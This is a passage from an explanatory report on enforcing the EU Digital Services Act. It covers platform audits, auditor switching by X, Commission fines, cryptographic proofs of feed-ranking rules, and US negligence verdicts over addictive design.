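The overall opinions are less informative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, since one failed duty is normally enough. X received one without failing any individual duty, because so many Commission investigations were open. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia, which had the same auditor in both years, went from complying with all 77 of its duties in 2024 to having the highest share of negative opinions of any service in 2025. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether its compliance deteriorated or the auditor became stricter.

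### When the Commission is already investigating

Auditors often decline to judge a duty that the Commission is investigating. In 2025 they reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for 17% to 18% of services. In Facebook's 2024 audit, EY skipped 14 provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. It argued that the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen.

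X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). X said it had assessed the data risks separately but could not produce the document. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when leaving the posts up could also create risk.

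X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. The next year it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and BDO did so. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it, but X's new report no longer contained a judgement on its most serious failures.

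Holznagel argues that nothing in the Act allows auditors to skip these duties, and that the duties matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The auditors' argument has some force when they are asked to confirm that a company complied, because unseen evidence could reveal a breach, but much less when they have found a breach themselves.

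Zhao (2026) makes this distinction in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* for claims such as "every external email had approval". One established exception contradicts such a claim, even if other records are missing, but supporting it requires records that cover every case. In X's case, unseen evidence might have stopped FTI from giving a positive opinion, but it would rarely excuse the gaps FTI had already found. A missing document is harder to judge, because the Commission might have a copy. But the Act requires platforms to give auditors all relevant data, so X should have been able to supply the document.

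### Whose criteria auditors use

Holznagel's broader criticism is that an auditor who adopts a company's definitions checks whether the company complied with its own reading of the law. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year and set the penalty at a 24-hour block within the affected region, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

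Auditors reply that interpreting the law isn't their job and that the Commission gave them no benchmarks. They also have to provide *reasonable assurance*, which means confirming that a statement is correct, not just reporting that they found no errors. Zornetta notes that few auditors had applied such a demanding standard to anything like a platform's moderation systems. Deloitte acknowledges that platforms interpreted terms differently, so some benchmarks varied significantly. KPMG says the opinions on systemic risk show a need for more guidance.

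This defence is reasonable for the risk duties, where even specialists disagree about what would be enough. It is less convincing elsewhere, because the Commission's rules allow auditors to reject a company's benchmark. According to Holistic AI's summary of the rules, an auditor that used different criteria from the platform's can give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Auditors can also supply a criterion themselves. The Act requires terms and conditions in clear language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the benchmark it used.

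If every auditor does this separately, their opinions will be hard to compare. The Knight-Georgetown Institute already likens the audits of recommender systems to "comparing apples to artichokes". Holznagel accepts some inconsistency, reasoning that companies, auditors, regulators and the public can gradually work out a shared meaning. They can do this only if the definitions are public. Without the audit report, few people outside Facebook would have known that the company's threshold was seven violations.

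A more basic limit is that the large audit firms don't vouch for the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY states that it offers no opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms are designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte include similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

### What the Commission has enforced

By December 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the Act, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. None of the fines was for how a social media feed ranks posts.

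The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, against X. It objected that X's ad archive lacked essential information and was hard to use, and that X put up barriers that kept researchers from public data. An outsider can check both objections by trying to use the archive and get the data. The third ground was that X's paid blue check marks misled users about who had a verified identity. "Deceptive" is a vaguer standard, so the Commission is willing to apply a vague standard when it thinks the case is strong.

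The finding on data access also casts doubt on X's first audit, in which FTI concluded from X's internal processes that the company complied with its duty to give researchers access. Even a relatively critical auditor can miss a failure if it examines the procedure for granting access but not what happens to researchers who apply.

The other two fines went to online marketplaces. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says AliExpress was fined over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November 2026 the Commission made new preliminary findings against Temu. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Temu penalised individual shops but not the traders who ran several of them, and often did not check product test reports.

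Regulators are now scrutinizing feed design too. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) identifies addictive design and children's safety as the main themes of that period. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the possible harm from features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, or taken effective measures against it. It announced another preliminary finding against TikTok in November (European Commission, 2026). A preliminary finding is not a final decision, and the company can respond to it or avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes.

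Auditors have not agreed on infinite scroll either. KPMG found that one platform received a negative opinion in 2025 under the Act's ban on manipulative design, partly because it uses infinite scroll. None of the many other platforms that use it received a negative opinion under that ban.

Regulators can sometimes act against an addictive feature by enforcing a yes-or-no duty. TikTok Lite gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. Platforms must assess risks before they launch anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and the Commission objected that TikTok had not done so. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission did not need to decide how much scrolling is too much, but it still had to decide that the launch was important enough to require an assessment.

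Cases over feeds are also slow and politically sensitive, so the lack of fines doesn't prove that vague duties are unenforceable. KPMG counted 15 investigations by January 2026. Only three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine against X. Albert expects strong opposition from the US government and some American companies to any decision on systemic risk. On December 4, 2026, the Commission began a six-week consultation on how well the Act has worked.

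### Proving which rule a platform used

Auditors who inspect a platform's code still have to trust that the same code ranks posts for the public. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to prove this without publishing the code. Their goal is procedural regularity, which requires every case to follow the same rule, fixed in advance. For a feed, the method would work as follows:

1. The platform writes its ranking rule as a program, adds a long random number and publishes a short fingerprint of the two together. This is a *cryptographic commitment*, much like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the platform can't find another rule that fits it.
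2. It publishes similar commitments to the data it will use, such as the available posts and the user's settings.
3. It runs the program and shows the user the result.
4. It publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that running the committed rule on the committed data gives exactly this result. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.
5. Anyone can check the proof. Users can ask the platform to open the commitment to their own data, and a court can order it to open the commitment to the rule. If the rule doesn't match the fingerprint, the platform has been caught.

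The random number in the first step stops rivals from confirming guesses about the rule. Without it, a rival that suspected the rule counted a reply as ten likes could compute the fingerprint of that rule and see whether it matched the operator's. If the rule itself makes random choices, as in a visa lottery, the operator must also commit to the source of randomness in advance, so that it can't keep drawing until its favourites win.

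A pack of cards can illustrate how a zero-knowledge proof works. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and keeps it face down. To prove that it is red, they can lay out all 26 black cards from the rest of the pack. Everyone now knows the colour of the hidden card, but not which card it is. Proofs for computer programs do the same thing with much more complicated mathematics.

These tools would fill gaps in the audits. If TikTok had published a dated commitment every time it changed its recommender, KPMG would at least have had a complete list of versions to test. A proof could also show that X runs the ranking code it has published. The main obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more computing power than running it, and a large platform ranks billions of posts a day with big neural networks. An auditor could ask for proofs on a random sample instead.

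A proof that a platform followed its ranking rule does not show that the rule is good. Suppose a platform commits to a rule that counts a reply as ten likes, and the rule puts a jab at immigrants above a photo of a friend's new baby. The proof shows that the platform followed its rule and treated this user like everyone else. The platform could produce an equally valid proof for a rule that counted a reply as a hundred likes, or one that ranked posts by how angry they made people.

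The same tools can prove some properties of the rule itself, such as that it never uses a person's religion as an input, but somebody first has to state the property precisely. Little of this work exists for duties like those in the DSA. Kekatos and colleagues found that the material there was almost entirely regulation and background rather than formal methods.

### Judging a design after someone is hurt

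Courts can also hold a platform responsible for harm that has already happened. On March 25, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable to a young woman who said the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, according to DW.

The main claim was *negligence*, so the jury had to decide whether the companies had been less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and whether that lack of care had harmed the plaintiff. The jury could answer both questions without defining the correct feed.

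US judges and legal scholars sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a platform has a million teenage users, and autoplay at night gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of harm worth $10,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If switching autoplay off at night would halve the risk and cost the company $2 million, it would prevent $5 million of harm, so leaving autoplay on is careless. If the change would prevent only $1 million of harm, leaving it on is reasonable. The formula compares the existing design with one alternative, so applying it doesn't require knowing which of all possible designs is best.

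Juries usually hear a looser version without numbers. Huamani and Ortutay describe one such case in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms and decided that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. A substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, so Meta's later statement that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" does not rule out the jury's finding.

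The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and then added punitive damages. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) gives the totals as $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

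The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case was more about safety on the platform than the order of posts.

Federal law generally protects US platforms from liability for what their users post, which is one reason plaintiffs sue over design features instead. Design is hard to separate from content in a ranking algorithm, because the algorithm's function is to choose which posts people see. An appeals court could decide whether a design claim is really a complaint about posts without saying how the feed should work.

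The Los Angeles verdict gives engineers little guidance. The phrase "design or operation" doesn't identify which feature was at fault. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers, but a company could fix that by adding a notice, without changing the feed. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, according to Good Morning America, and another jury could see the same evidence differently. One juror said the group wanted the companies "to feel it", which is a reason to punish them but doesn't tell engineers what design would be acceptable.

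Hindsight is also a problem because jurors meet one person who was harmed, but not the users who would have been worse off under a different design. When researchers hid toxic posts from people's feeds, for example, the users became lonelier. A company that had added such a filter as a precaution could have hurt some of the people it meant to protect.

### Vague duties and precise ones

One objection to the DSA is that its vague duties let companies set their own tests, and the audits support this. Facebook decided what "timely" and "frequently" meant, and EY accepted that users could select a feed even though Facebook then failed to keep their selection.

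The opposite objection is that precise duties encourage companies to meet a numerical target without serving its purpose. If the law required an answer to every complaint within 72 hours, a platform could comply by automatically rejecting them all just before the deadline. Text with short words and sentences can get a good readability score even if it is misleading. Meta reached its numerical targets for housing ads using software that sometimes showed the ads to fewer people in every group. Solarova and colleagues, who want more rigorous audits, also warn that too much standardisation would produce rigid rules that can't keep up with changing algorithms.

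A precise duty is riskier the less closely its requirement matches its purpose. A complete ad archive is useful in itself, so a company that does the minimum still provides most of the benefit. But a company can meet a deadline for handling complaints and still treat users unfairly. This suggests using exact rules for archives, data access and lasting user settings, and broader standards for risks to health or elections.

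Companies could still propose tests for the broader standards, provided that they fix the tests before the audit and someone else can reject them. Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim are a useful model. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the cases and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Users control their feeds" fails these conditions. A better claim would be "everyone who turned off profiling in March kept that setting until they changed it". The platform's logs and the auditor's own test accounts could provide the evidence, and a single unexplained reset would refute the claim.

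Regulators can also add detail later, as the Commission did in July 2025 when it published guidelines on protecting children. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI had also criticised X, so the choice of auditor may matter as much as the guidelines. Companies can also treat guidelines as a checklist, and Meta's statement that it has "fully integrated" them is not evidence that children on Instagram are safer.

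Negligence law offers some protection against companies that meet only a numerical requirement, because in the United States complying with a regulation usually doesn't rule out a finding of negligence. A platform that met a 72-hour deadline by rejecting every complaint shortly before it expired could still lose in court if its conduct hurt someone. But the injured person would have to prove that the platform caused the harm, which is much harder for a voter misled by a feed than for a teenager whose medical records document an injury.
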